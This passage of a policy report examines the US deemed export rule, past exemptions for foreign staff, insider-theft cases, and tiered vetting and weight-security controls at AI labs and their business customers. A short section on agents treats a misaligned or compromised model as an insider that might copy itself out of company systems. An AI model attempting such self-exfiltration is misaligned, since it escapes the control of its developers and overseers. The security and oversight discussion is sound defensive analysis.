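No published study appears to isolate the effect of the deemed export rule on hiring, patents or scientific collaboration. Economists usually measure a policy's effect by comparing the people or firms it affects with similar ones it does not. The deemed export rule has applied to every American employer for decades, so there is no obvious comparison group, and the government keeps license applications confidential. Studies of related policies give some idea of what the effect might be.

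Export controls on goods are the closest comparison. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Crosignani, Han and colleagues compared American companies whose Chinese customers came under US export controls with other suppliers. The affected companies together lost about $130 billion in stock market value, and their profits, bank borrowing and employment fell. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers whom the government had not targeted.

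The fall in employment came from lost sales, so it is not direct evidence about foreign staff. It is more relevant that companies also pulled back from customers whom no rule covered, much as an employer might turn away refugees over export rules that do not apply to them. Controls with heavy penalties and unclear limits may generally lead to this kind of overcaution. However, the study cannot separate caution about the rules from ordinary business worry about China.

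Studies of scientists have measured the effects of the political climate more than those of any single rule. *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, used career histories and publication records to show that between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to attend an American doctoral program. Those who did attend became 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating. The students went more often to other English-speaking countries. Anti-Chinese feeling in the United States appeared to lower the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists there by 2 to 6 percent.

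In those years, new export controls coincided with a trade war, federal investigations of researchers with Chinese ties and tighter visa checks, and the study's design cannot separate their effects. The study also relied on inferred ethnicity, so some of the scientists it counted were probably American citizens. If so, some of the harm fell on people the deemed export rule does not cover.

Visa policy is separate from the deemed export rule, but it offers the best evidence on how companies respond to limits on their use of foreign staff. The economist Britta Glennon studied the large 2004 cut in H-1B visas and the later visa lotteries in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024). Multinationals that could not get the visas they wanted hired more people at their foreign offices, particularly in Canada, India and China. She estimated that companies added about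 0.4 jobs abroad for each visa they failed to get, and that the most international companies added about 0.9.

The estimates cover an earlier period and all skilled H-1B work. A license requirement should move fewer jobs abroad than a refused visa, because an engineer who cannot see one project can still work on others. For a Chinese engineer, though, the export rules make an office like the one in Toronto more attractive, because it can often give him access without a license.

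## Exemptions for whole workforces and approved organizations

The engineer in San Francisco needs a license for her chip file because BIS applies some controls to people as well as shipments. Its October 2022 controls on AI chips applied to shipments but exempted most foreign nationals. BIS has made similar exemptions several times since, usually when American companies already employed many foreign specialists.

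### The chip controls of October 2022

The 2022 rule required a license to send advanced AI chips and the technology behind them to China. According to BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), the new controls did not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports. A Chinese citizen in California could therefore keep designing AI chips that her employer could not ship to Shanghai without a license.

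Nationals of Iran, North Korea and Syria still needed licenses because BIS did not waive the separate anti-terrorism controls on the same technology. Older controls on chipmaking also stayed in force, so an employer may still need a license to show a Chinese engineer a manufacturing file.

BIS also reasoned that people could not unlearn technology they already knew, so an Iranian engineer needed no license for what she had lawfully seen before the rule. She did need one before seeing anything different, even if it fell under the same entry on the control list. In chip design, this exemption might last for one generation of products.

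When BIS tightened the chip controls in October 2023, it invited comments on applying them to deemed exports, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, but the exemption remained in place.

Chris McGuire worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House. In Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026), an interview published four days after Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic, he said the Biden administration had generally exempted most controls on emerging technology from the deemed export rule because it worried about the effect on business in the United States. He was speaking from memory, but BIS gave similar reasons in writing in 2024.

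### Quantum computers and advanced chips

In September 2024 BIS added 18 entries to its control list, covering quantum computers, metal 3D printing, chipmaking equipment and gate-all-around transistors, the newest transistor design. Employers needed no license to share most of this technology with an Indian engineer. But for staff from countries that BIS considers security risks or that are under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, BIS set different terms for each technology.

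| Technology | License for a Chinese engineer already working with it on September 6, 2024 | License for one hired later |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | No | No |
| Gate-all-around transistors | No | Yes |
| Metal 3D printing | No | Yes |
| Certain etching equipment for making chips | No | No |

Quantum companies got the broadest relief from a license requirement. BIS issued a general license that covers their current and future staff from China and similar countries, except people on a government restricted list. The agency explained that more than half of quantum-related degrees in the United States go to temporary residents, and that requiring licenses for these employees would be "devastating" to progress in the field.

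In return, employers must send BIS a yearly report with the information they would normally put in a license application, and notify it within 30 days when one of these employees leaves. BIS can then require a license for a particular person's continued access. This takes nearly as much paperwork as applying for a license, but the engineer can work while BIS reviews it.

For gate-all-around transistors, the general license covers only people whom companies already employed on September 6, 2024. It extends to future versions of the technology, so these engineers avoid the problem of the Iranian engineer in 2022, who needed a license for anything new. Companies must report on these employees every year and cannot use the license for chipmaking equipment or parts that they develop or produce at the direction of a company based in China.

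BIS justified this exemption differently, saying that chip companies already limit access, vet employees and require confidentiality agreements because they regard their manufacturing methods as trade secrets. The agency said it had no comparable information about metal 3D printing, so it required licenses for new hires from these countries. Whether an industry was exempted apparently depended partly on how much officials knew about its workforce and security.

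The quantum exemption may not be permanent. In the same rule, BIS asked companies how many people would need licenses if it ended the exemption, and whether they would move research or manufacturing elsewhere. It said it would use the answers when considering future requirements.

### The January 2025 control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule was the only rule that put model weights on the control list, and it largely excluded deemed exports. Under the text BIS published, the license requirement did not apply to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in the United States or 18 partner countries, including Britain, Canada, Japan and Taiwan.

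A Chinese citizen on OpenAI's permanent staff could therefore have worked with the weights of its best model without a license. If she had worked for the California office of a Chinese company, her employer would have needed a license, and BIS would have presumed against granting it. The exemption depended on where the employer was headquartered, not on the employee's citizenship.

The EAR's definition of "permanent" covers employees hired for at least a year and long-term contractors who work full time for the company, so a summer intern or a visiting professor would probably have needed a license to receive the weights. The September 2024 general licenses did not require permanent employment, and BIS said that newly hired staff could qualify.

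BIS wrote that even one diversion of model weights could pose extreme risks, because a terrorist group that obtained them could keep the model's full abilities permanently. It also noted that anyone with basic computer equipment could copy the weights. Weights could be diverted from inside a company too, so the exemption suggests that officials thought requiring licenses for the developers' own staff would do more harm than good.

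BIS also did not restrict remote access, arguing that controlling weights while allowing access through programming interfaces would let people around the world benefit from advanced models. In June 2026, by contrast, Lutnick restricted both the developer's foreign staff and its remote customers. BIS never enforced the control on weights and removed the entry in November 2026.

### The trusted-entity proposal

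The idea of approving employers instead of employees is much older than these rules. After the dispute over country of birth, BIS set up an advisory committee chaired by Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of the defense company Lockheed Martin. Its December 2007 report, *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization*, concluded that the existing system no longer served its purpose.

The Deemed Export Advisory Committee proposed a voluntary category of "trusted entities". A company or university that met certain standards would get simpler treatment for its foreign staff. A multinational could include its foreign subsidiaries, so that people and ideas could move between its offices without separate licenses. The committee also wanted the government to control fewer technologies and protect them better.

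However, for people who still needed review, it recommended considering birthplace, earlier residence and past activities as well as current citizenship. This reopened a question BIS had settled in 2006. Trusted employers would have had more freedom, but foreign engineers at employers outside the program could have faced closer scrutiny than before.

BIS asked for public comments in 2008 on the proposals about technologies and personal background, but it did not create the trusted-entity category. That October it proposed a similar measure, a license exception for transfers within a company. The exception would have let an approved multinational share controlled technology among its offices and with its foreign employees. The company would have needed a control plan with much the same elements as a technology control plan, along with confidentiality agreements, and would have had to report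 to BIS. The agency never issued a final rule.

BIS had more success approving customers abroad. In 2007 it created the validated end-user program, under which it vets a company once and suppliers can then ship listed goods to the company's approved sites without individual licenses. The program began with China, and one of the first companies approved was SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker. In December 2020 BIS put SMIC on the Entity List over its suspected military ties. In August 2025 it withdrew approval from the Chinese plants of two South Korean chipmakers, Samsung and SK Hynix, with 120 days' notice.

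These reversals show that approval of an organization can outlast the facts that justified it. It can also end because policy has changed, and every site that relied on it must then find another form of authorization at once.

In January 2025 BIS set conditions for approving data centers under the program. An applicant needed a good record or a credible plan for physical, computer and personnel security. Neither the company nor its staff, in their professional roles, could have ties to certain foreign military or intelligence bodies. Approved companies had to report twice a year and open their records to inspection. These conditions covered employees' conduct without requiring a license for each employee.

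### Vetting at nuclear plants

The Energy Department controls American help with foreign nuclear power under its Part 810 rules. Like the Commerce Department, it treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee in the United States as a transfer abroad. Citizens of countries on a list of approved destinations generally need no individual authorization.

Since 2015, a person from another country, such as China, has also been able to work with most of this technology at a US plant without one. The person must work lawfully for a US employer, sign a confidentiality agreement and pass the vetting for unescorted access to the plant, and the employer must report to the Energy Department. The exemption does not cover the most sensitive technology, such as uranium enrichment.

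The vetting for unescorted access is stricter than an ordinary background check. Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules require a plant to check a worker's identity, work history, credit and criminal record, and to arrange a psychological assessment. Supervisors and colleagues must then watch for worrying behavior. American workers go through the same process because the commission is also concerned about sabotage.

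This is probably the best model for relying on an employer's judgment, because the government sets the standard and inspects the plants. But the exemption is narrow. A Chinese engineer who moves from a reactor in Georgia to a design office without a nuclear license loses it, although she knows the same things and has passed the same checks. AI companies have no comparable federal vetting system that an exemption could rely on.

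### Approved companies under AUKUS

In September 2024 the State Department lifted license requirements for much of the defense trade among the United States, Britain and Australia. The exemption applies between "authorized users". American companies qualify by registering with the department, as long as they are not barred from defense trade. British and Australian organizations apply through their own governments, and the State Department reviews them before they join the list of authorized users. A separate list excludes some sensitive technology from the exemption.

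Approval of a company does not automatically cover its staff. Under the rules as State published them in August 2024, an approved British company may share unclassified weapons data with an employee who is a citizen of both Britain and Iran if she holds a security clearance equivalent to the American "secret" level. An Iranian citizen in Britain on a work visa does not qualify under that provision, so her employer would need a license or another exemption, such as the one that relies on screening for substantive contacts.

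The exemption therefore removes the need for licenses between companies but leaves some sorting of staff by nationality within them. Lutnick went further in his June 26 letter, which covered foreign staff of any nationality at the organizations he listed.

### Asking where the company has its headquarters

The newest chip controls focus even less on individuals. In a rule that took effect in November 2023, BIS required licenses for advanced chips going to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, and to their subsidiaries anywhere in the world. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

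In November 2026 BIS extended this headquarters test to companies that rent computing power. According to the BIS (2026) announcement, the purpose was to prevent the use of remote access through third countries to get around limits on shipments. The test depends on where a customer's ultimate parent is based, so it also covers subsidiaries.

The license requirement applies to chips for a data center that provides such customers with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure BIS uses to compare chips. That equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 design. Morrison Foerster explains that operators must add up the processing performance of data centers that work as one system, and that the rule also applies if they change customers after the chips arrive.

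The total depends on where the customer or its parent company is headquartered, not on the nationality of the customer's staff. A Chinese citizen who uses the data center for an American bank in Singapore does not add to the total, but a British citizen who does the same work for a Chinese company's London subsidiary does. The same BIS rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters if the seller reports the sale.

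A headquarters test needs far less information than a nationality test. A data center can look up a corporate customer's address and owners, but it would have to ask the customer for every employee's citizenship. However, a headquarters test can miss people and companies that worry the government. An employee of an American company can pass results to someone in China, and a company can move its headquarters, as the AI start-up Manus did in 2025, from China to Singapore. A test based on a company's "ultimate parent" covers a relocated subsidiary more easily than a company that has moved entirely.

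Screening falls largely to the companies involved. In January, BIS (2026) required buyers under certain chip licenses to check their remote users and block unauthorized ones. Applicants also had to list any remote users who were located, or whose ultimate parent company was located, in one of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

### Who gains, and who carries the risk

Approving a group is much faster than licensing its members individually. The 2024 general licenses took effect on the day BIS published them, while the average license application in 2025 took 62 days. Employees covered by the general licenses could do the work they were hired for without waiting for a review.

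The gate-all-around exemption helps established employers more than new ones. It covers no employees at a chip company founded in 2025, so that company needs a license for every Chinese engineer who will work with the technology. An established competitor can keep the Chinese engineers it had in September 2024, although that group shrinks as people leave. The general license is unclear about whether it still covers an engineer who changes employers. If it does not, she has a reason to stay, and her employer has less reason to raise her pay.

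Programs that require an application also favor organizations with compliance departments, but an exemption does not have to favor large companies. The quantum license covers a new start-up on the same terms as IBM, and the control on weights exempted staff at any developer headquartered in an eligible country.

The case for letting employers do the screening depends on whether their interests match the government's. They match well for a manufacturing method, because a chipmaker would lose money if a rival in China learned it. The match is weaker for an AI model whose users could attack someone else. The developer has good reason to protect its weights, but it earns money when more people use the model and may bear only part of the harm from an attack.

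An exemption also makes the government rely more on the employer to catch insiders. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who worked as an engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers to his personal account in 2022 and 2023. According to the Justice Department, he pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop and converted it to PDF files, which helped him avoid detection. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

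A license might not have stopped him, because Commerce approves most applications and then relies on the employer's security. But a license review gives the FBI and the intelligence agencies a chance to find foreign ties that an employer cannot see. The quantum license keeps part of that check because employees' names are reported to BIS, though BIS may receive them months after the access begins. BIS does not appear to have published how many people these reports cover, or whether it has ever withdrawn anyone's access because of one.

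## Controlling access inside an AI company

When the government exempts a whole workforce from licensing, the employer has to decide what each employee may access. AI companies already make that decision about their models, without a federal standard to follow. Officials, senators, lawyers and security engineers have given them very different advice.

### Excluding people by nationality

Before June 2026, administration officials raised the idea of barring foreign employees of US AI companies from the most advanced models, according to Just Security's summary of a report by The Information. Companies objected, and the executive order that President Trump signed that month did not include the ban. Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic then imposed much the same restriction on that company's foreign staff.

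Republican senators have made a fuller public case for exclusion, although it concerned government laboratories. On January 13, 2026, Senate Intelligence Committee Chairman Tom Cotton and ten colleagues asked the Energy Department to bar Chinese nationals from every national laboratory's sites, information and technology. They wanted to protect the Genesis Mission, the department's project to build an AI and supercomputing platform for science. According to MeriTalk, the senators noted that 3,200 Chinese nationals had received approval to access the laboratories in fiscal 2024.

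The senators did not think vetting would be enough. They said the department could not keep up with the number of applicants and might miss ties to the Chinese Communist Party. They also said Beijing could compel people with no such ties to hand over what they had learned. This last argument is the hardest to answer, because a background check cannot detect pressure that has not started yet, and a scientist might work honestly for years before officials pressure her through her parents.

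Their proposed ban would go further than export law, which does not restrict permanent residents. The Washington Times (2026) quotes their complaint that the count of 3,200 did not include permanent residents, who could add "hundreds, perhaps thousands" more.

### Vetting people according to their access

Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel of the Law Reform Institute, writing in Just Security, want companies to check people more closely as their access becomes more dangerous. They point out that the government already grades its own jobs by how much damage the holder could do. Their plan has three levels:

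- Most employees would go through only a check of their immigration status and of the government's restricted-party lists.
- People who use unreleased models, or who test models for weapons or hacking abilities, would also go through a review of their substantive contacts with countries of concern, like the one that foreign employers already use under the ITAR.
- The few who could copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would answer a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting. The company would adapt the government's criteria for security clearances, which include foreign influence and financial vulnerability.

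A company can look for much of this itself, but only the government has intelligence files. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. It lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the possible forms of help, but does not require any agency to help with vetting. The agencies' 120-day deadline passed on October 3, and there appears to be no public account of any vetting under the memorandum.

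A week after the president offered help with vetting, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license for all its foreign staff, including any who would have passed vetting.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from the leading AI companies, has a more detailed scheme. It is named after Security Level 5, a standard of protection meant to hold off the most capable governments. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sorts employees into five levels. The lowest level requires only baseline checks, while people at the top two are interviewed and investigators check their answers with references. The draft calls this the closest private companies can come to a government clearance, but leaves open whether it is strong enough.

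The draft also does not specify which checks on non-US citizens would be equivalent to those on Americans. An investigator in California can visit an applicant's former manager in Ohio but may have no safe or lawful way to interview one in Beijing. A strict requirement for verified references could therefore exclude many Chinese applicants even if it did not mention nationality.

### Securing the weights against every insider

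Another approach is to assume that some employee will eventually try to steal, and to make theft difficult for every employee. Thiergart and colleagues combine their vetting levels with technical controls that apply to everyone.

The weights would stay in enclaves, isolated parts of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Only tested and digitally signed code could run there, so nobody could open a session and type commands. A physical limit on outgoing data would make copying the weights out very slow, even for an attacker who had defeated every other control. Any sensitive operation on the weights would need approval from two people, at least one of them at the highest level.

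These controls suit the threat the draft describes, an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. But they would slow research considerably. Scientists who study a model's internal workings need direct access to its weights, and the draft would require them to submit each experiment for testing and signing first.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to reach this standard, covering hardware, software, facilities and personnel. Technical controls reduce how much a company has to trust each person, but vetting is still necessary because two dishonest custodians could approve each other's requests.

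### Two insider cases

The best-known insider case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the seven trade secret counts. Law360 quotes him as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

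On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, MLex reports.

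Ding joined Google in May 2019, and vetting him then would have found no job offer. He started copying files to a personal account three years later, when a Chinese start-up was recruiting him. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, he founded his own company in China while still at Google and told investors that he could copy Google's supercomputer.

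A ban on Chinese nationals would have kept Ding from the files, as the senators would expect. Whether the deemed export rule applied to him depends on his immigration status, which the department did not give in its announcement. Repeated vetting might have worked if he had disclosed the job talks or Google had heard about them. Blocking uploads to personal accounts would have been the most direct remedy, and it would also have worked against an American employee. But Ding disguised the copied material before uploading it, so a company would need controls that detect altered files.

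Ding took no model weights, so a company that guarded only its weights would have missed him.

The other case involved Chenguang Gong, a dual citizen of the United States and China, who transferred more than 3,600 files from a Los Angeles-area company that developed military sensors, including technology for detecting missile launches. The U.S. Department of Justice announced a 46-month sentence, about four times as long as Ding's. Because Gong was a U.S. citizen, he was not a foreign person under the deemed export rule, and a ban on Chinese nationals would have covered him only if it included dual citizens.

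Two cases are too few to show how much nationality matters. Prosecutors only see thefts that somebody detects, and they have looked especially hard for links to China. Nobody appears to have published rates of insider theft at AI companies, by nationality or any other characteristic.

### What the companies have disclosed

In April 2026 two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, tried to get better information. They wrote to the heads of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026) includes the standard text. Among other things, the senators asked:

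- how many people have direct or indirect privileged access to the weights, and how that number has changed
- how many Chinese nationals the company employs, and how many of them have that access
- which jobs, if any, the company considers too sensitive for Chinese nationals
- whether the company tells the government when it suspects that someone has stolen weights.

The senators cited Ding's conviction and said Chinese policy had motivated him. Four months later, Judge Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese state. The senators also cited a 2025 report that Chinese intelligence pressures Chinese citizens abroad who work on frontier AI, particularly those with family or money in China, and the ruling does not affect that evidence.

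Answers were due on May 26, but none of the nine companies appears to have published its reply. Banks later told Fox he had worked on a provision for the annual defense bill that would require AI companies with government contracts to report potential insider threats.

Companies publish general commitments on security. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 developers and lists security for model weights as a common element. Anthropic gave more detail than most in May 2025, when it said that access to the weights of its strongest model required approval from two people and that it had begun limiting how much data could leave the systems where the weights were held. Its security standard at the time did not cover threats from sophisticated insiders. No leading company appears to have said how many of its employees can access its model weights.

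### A tiered plan, step by step

Suppose the engineer from China, still on an H-1B visa, leaves her chip company for an AI lab that applies the kind of plan Khawam and Schnabel recommend. Before she arrives, the lab grades each job by the worst thing a person in it could do. Her access then depends on her job, and she gets more only when a manager explains why she needs it.

**Ordinary tools.** On a foreign-national employee's first day, the lab checks her immigration status and whether her name is on the government's lists. She can then use the same models as any customer, and the lab keeps ordinary account records. She needs no license for this unless BIS sends the lab a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, although an answer containing controlled technology could still count as a release to her.

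**Unreleased models.** A month later she joins a team that tests a new model on programming tasks. The lab reviews her travel, property, income and contacts abroad, and records her prompts and the model's answers under her name. She probably doesn't need a license just to use the model.

A lab might not want to review everyone who works with an internal model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes stricter default security only for internal models that pose more risk than the company's best public one. A slightly faster version of a released model would not need the stricter security by default.

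**Dangerous-capability tests.** The lab then wants to test whether the model would help someone make a toxin. Its export specialists first work out which rules would cover a successful answer. If the answer would fall under the EAR, the lab needs a license before the engineer can read it, unless the information is public. If it might fall under the ITAR, the lab assigns the test to somebody else, because the State Department would refuse a license.

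She can still build the software that runs the test, using harmless questions, and see that the model passed 14 of 20 tasks, since that score doesn't reveal how to make the toxin. The lab keeps the transcripts in a restricted folder, records who opens them, and checks reports for controlled details before sharing them more widely.

A foreign-national employee who moves to the team that runs the model on the lab's servers goes through the most demanding review. A second person must approve every operation that copies or moves the model's weights, and the lab records each command. The employee usually needs no export license, because weights are no longer on the Bureau of Industry and Security's control list.

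Under the current rules, the engineer could work with the lab's most valuable files without a license but might need one to read the transcript of a safety test, so export law is a poor guide to how closely a lab should vet people.

| Access | Who goes through screening | What the lab records | License for a Chinese national today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | Everyone: status and government lists | Account activity | No |
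| Unreleased models | Users: contacts with countries of concern | Every prompt and answer | Probably not for use alone |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Testers and people who read transcripts: contacts and export status | Prompts, answers and everyone who opens them | Yes, if the answers contain controlled technology; refused for weapons data |
| Weights | Custodians: full questionnaire and continuous vetting | Every command, copy and approval | Usually no |

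Screening has to continue after the first check. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* calls for a new check every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, as well as after a warning sign or a move to a more sensitive job. When an engineer changes teams, the lab should also remove any access she no longer needs, because old permissions tend to accumulate and employees rarely report having too many.

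### How many people each option stops

The illustrative lab has 1,000 technical staff, including 400 foreign persons, 120 of whom are Chinese nationals. Six hundred people use unreleased models, of whom 50 run dangerous-capability tests and another 25 can access the weights. The foreign share is assumed to be the same at every level of access. All of these numbers are guesses, and a real lab could replace them with its own.

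| What the rule covers | Staff with this access | Stopped if it bars foreign persons | Stopped if it bars Chinese nationals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 25 | 10 | 3 |
| Weights and dangerous-capability tests | 75 | 30 | 9 |
| All unreleased models | 600 | 240 | 72 |
| Any use of the lab's models | 1,000 | 400 | 120 |

Extending the rule from tests to all unreleased models bars eight times as many people. If each of them does a quarter less useful work without the best model, as in the earlier licensing example, the lab loses 60 staff-years of work every year by barring foreign persons from unreleased models. If it bars them from any use, it loses 100, a tenth of its technical staff's output.

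Excluding people only from the weights is much cheaper, so its value depends on how well nationality predicts theft. Suppose one of the 25 people with access to the weights intends to steal them. If nationality makes no difference, removing the three Chinese nationals has a 12 percent chance of removing the thief. If each Chinese national is ten times as likely to be the thief as each of the other 22 people, the chance is 58 percent.

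That would be a real gain for moving three people to other jobs, and it is the best argument for exclusion at this level. But even under an assumption that strongly favors exclusion, the thief stays 42 percent of the time. Requiring two people to approve every copy hinders the thief in all of these cases, and the lab would need that rule anyway. Choosing whom to move by nationality could also lead to a national-origin discrimination claim.

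The argument is much weaker for ordinary use, because the 120 Chinese nationals who prompt a model cannot copy its weights that way. They could try to distill it by collecting huge numbers of answers, but the lab would see that in its records.

Vetting everyone would also be a lot of work, since checking 1,000 people every 18 months means at least 667 checks a year. The SL5 draft would require much more at the top level. It puts every system with network access to protected models in secure rooms, where anyone without the highest level of vetting needs a constant escort. If the lab's unreleased models qualified for that protection, all 600 of their users would need top-level vetting or an escort. The draft is meant for models that could automate AI research, so a lab would not have to apply it to every internal model. Still, a vetting plan that seems to affect 25 people could end up affecting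 most of the company.

### Background checks in California

Most leading US developers are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act regulates background checks. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a person's character or way of life must tell the person in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and let the person request a copy of the report.

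These duties cause little trouble in an ordinary check of past jobs, but in a counterintelligence check they could reveal to a suspect what investigators know. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonprofit that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that such an assessment is "not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". He said the law can stop companies from checking for foreign influence at all.

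Khawam and Schnabel suggest two ways around the problem. Under Memorandum 11, the government could do the sensitive part of the check, keep the evidence and send the company only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state's procedural requirements for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and leave the rest of the law unchanged.

Either solution would take a protection away from the employee. With the right to a copy, she can discover that the investigator confused her with somebody who has the same name, a common problem with Chinese names written in Latin letters. If a federal agency sent the lab an unfavorable recommendation without reasons, an engineer could lose her project and never learn what to correct. A fair version would need an appeal process, perhaps before an official who could see the evidence. Neither the memorandum nor the essay describes one.

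If the lab's own staff did the checks, the rules on outside reports might not apply, but other privacy laws would. Thiergart and colleagues list Illinois's law on biometric data and monitoring in California among their unsolved problems.

### Foreign safety testers

Some of the people who most need to see a model's dangerous answers are specialists its developer brings in from outside, including Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) explain in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that this creates a licensing problem because sending the results of a biological weapons test to a British colleague in California can be an export to Britain.

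For civilian technology, the problem is often manageable. BIS requires no license to send certain biological technology to members of the Australia Group, 43 governments, not including China, that coordinate controls on chemical and biological weapons. Another exception covers some work with foreign government agencies on biodefense or preventing the spread of weapons, which could help the British institute but not a private consultant. BIS can also approve repeated transfers to named people for several years.

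Access to weapons data is harder to manage. The State Department's exemptions for Britain, Canada and Australia exclude controlled information about biological agents, so a British expert needs authorization to read a model's instructions for weaponizing anthrax, even if her opinion would be useful.

A license can take a month or more, but companies often want to finish testing within weeks. Bloomfield and colleagues say a developer can delay its release, test with only US citizens and lose expertise, or break the law. They name no company that has narrowed its tests for this reason. But in an October 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorization to run chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests without individual licenses.

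American testers might worry that getting a model to describe a biological weapon breaks the EAR's rule against helping weapons programs. The essay argues that such testing should not count as a violation and asks BIS to confirm this.

The essay also proposes an exception for approved testing organizations, which would screen their staff, keep records for the government and accept audits. The exception might cover only people from low-risk countries. With that limit, it would help the British institute but not the Chinese engineer. It would also give these organizations the information that the controls are meant to contain, so the audits would need to be good.

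Lutnick's June 12 letter made the problem worse because it covered every destination. Anthropic then needed a license to let Britain's institute test Fable 5 again, just as the US government was asking whether the model's safeguards worked.

### AI agents that work for foreign employees

AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a person's behalf, do not fit easily into a plan that gives each person an account. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct kind of insider that might try to copy itself out of the company's systems, although this draft has no controls specific to that risk. Grassley and Banks asked the companies whether they would tell the government if an agent tried to take model weights. An agent can also cause problems by doing exactly what a foreign employee asks.

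Suppose the engineer asks an agent that can search all the company's files why a test failed, and it summarizes the answer from a restricted transcript. The lab has released the contents to her, although no colleague decided to share them. The lab can prevent this by giving an agent no more access than the person it works for has.

Limiting each AI agent to the files its user may open stops working when agents cooperate. A foreign-national employee's agent may ask for help from an American colleague's agent, which may quote a file that she cannot open. The lab would need to attach the restriction to the text itself, so that it carries over from one agent to the next, and check it again before any text reaches a person.

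If an agent reads a controlled file for a foreign-national employee but shows her nothing from it, there is probably no release, since BIS has said that theoretical access is not enough. However, she could often find the contents in the agent's working notes, so those need the same protection as the file. An agent should not count as the second approver for a transfer of weights, because an employee could then approve her own request by instructing the agent.

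A license requirement for the model itself, like the one in June, would also raise the question of what counts as use. If an American's agent writes code with the restricted model and saves it in the shared library, foreign colleagues who edit the code are probably not using the model. They probably are using it if they can send the agent tasks and receive its answers. The lab would have to trace each job to the person who first asked for it, even if the job had passed through several agents. BIS does not appear to have issued guidance on any of this.

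## Controlling access inside a multinational customer

An AI developer knows who its own employees are, but it may know little about a business customer beyond its name and billing details. If a government restricts a model by nationality, the customer has to do most of the work of checking who is allowed to use it, across foreign offices, contractors and software the developer cannot see.

A hypothetical insurer in Chicago has 10,000 employees. Six thousand work in the United States, 600 of them on temporary visas. The rest work for subsidiaries in Toronto (1,000), London (1,000) and Bengaluru (2,000), and 50 of them are Americans on assignment. An Indian outsourcing firm supplies another 500 people, all Indian citizens, with 100 in Chicago on visas and 400 in Bengaluru. The insurer has built an advanced AI model into the software its staff use to review claims.

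Suppose the Commerce Department restricts that model using the wording of Lutnick's first letter, and the developer asks its business customers to keep foreign persons from using it. Anthropic did not try this in June because it shut off access for everyone.

### Which company has access

Export law treats each subsidiary as a separate company. The Toronto, London and Bengaluru subsidiaries are foreign persons, so the developer would need a license before any of them could use the model, even if the Chicago parent signed the contract. The safe harbors for deemed reexports would not help.

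The order restricted foreign-owned customers as companies, regardless of their employees' nationalities. On June 12, the day of Lutnick's letter, Anthropic (2026) announced that Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian technology company, would give Anthropic's Claude models to 50,000 employees across 56 countries. The order barred TCS from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic named no particular model in the announcement, and its other models stayed online, so TCS could still have started with those.

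A narrower order would require more sorting. If BIS restricted a model only for Chinese and Russian nationals, TCS would have to find perhaps a handful of people among 50,000. Checking documents at ten minutes per person would take about 8,300 hours. TCS would need nearly 90 people working full-time to finish within 12 working days, which is how long the June order lasted.

### Which users are foreign persons

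In Chicago, the insurer's visa holders lose access and its green-card holders keep it. Americans on assignment abroad lose it too, because the order covered every destination.

The order therefore shuts out 46 percent of the workforce (the 600 visa holders and all 4,000 people abroad), along with the 500 contractors. A manager who went by citizenship alone would wrongly bar green-card holders in Chicago and wrongly admit Americans in London.

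### What the login system knows

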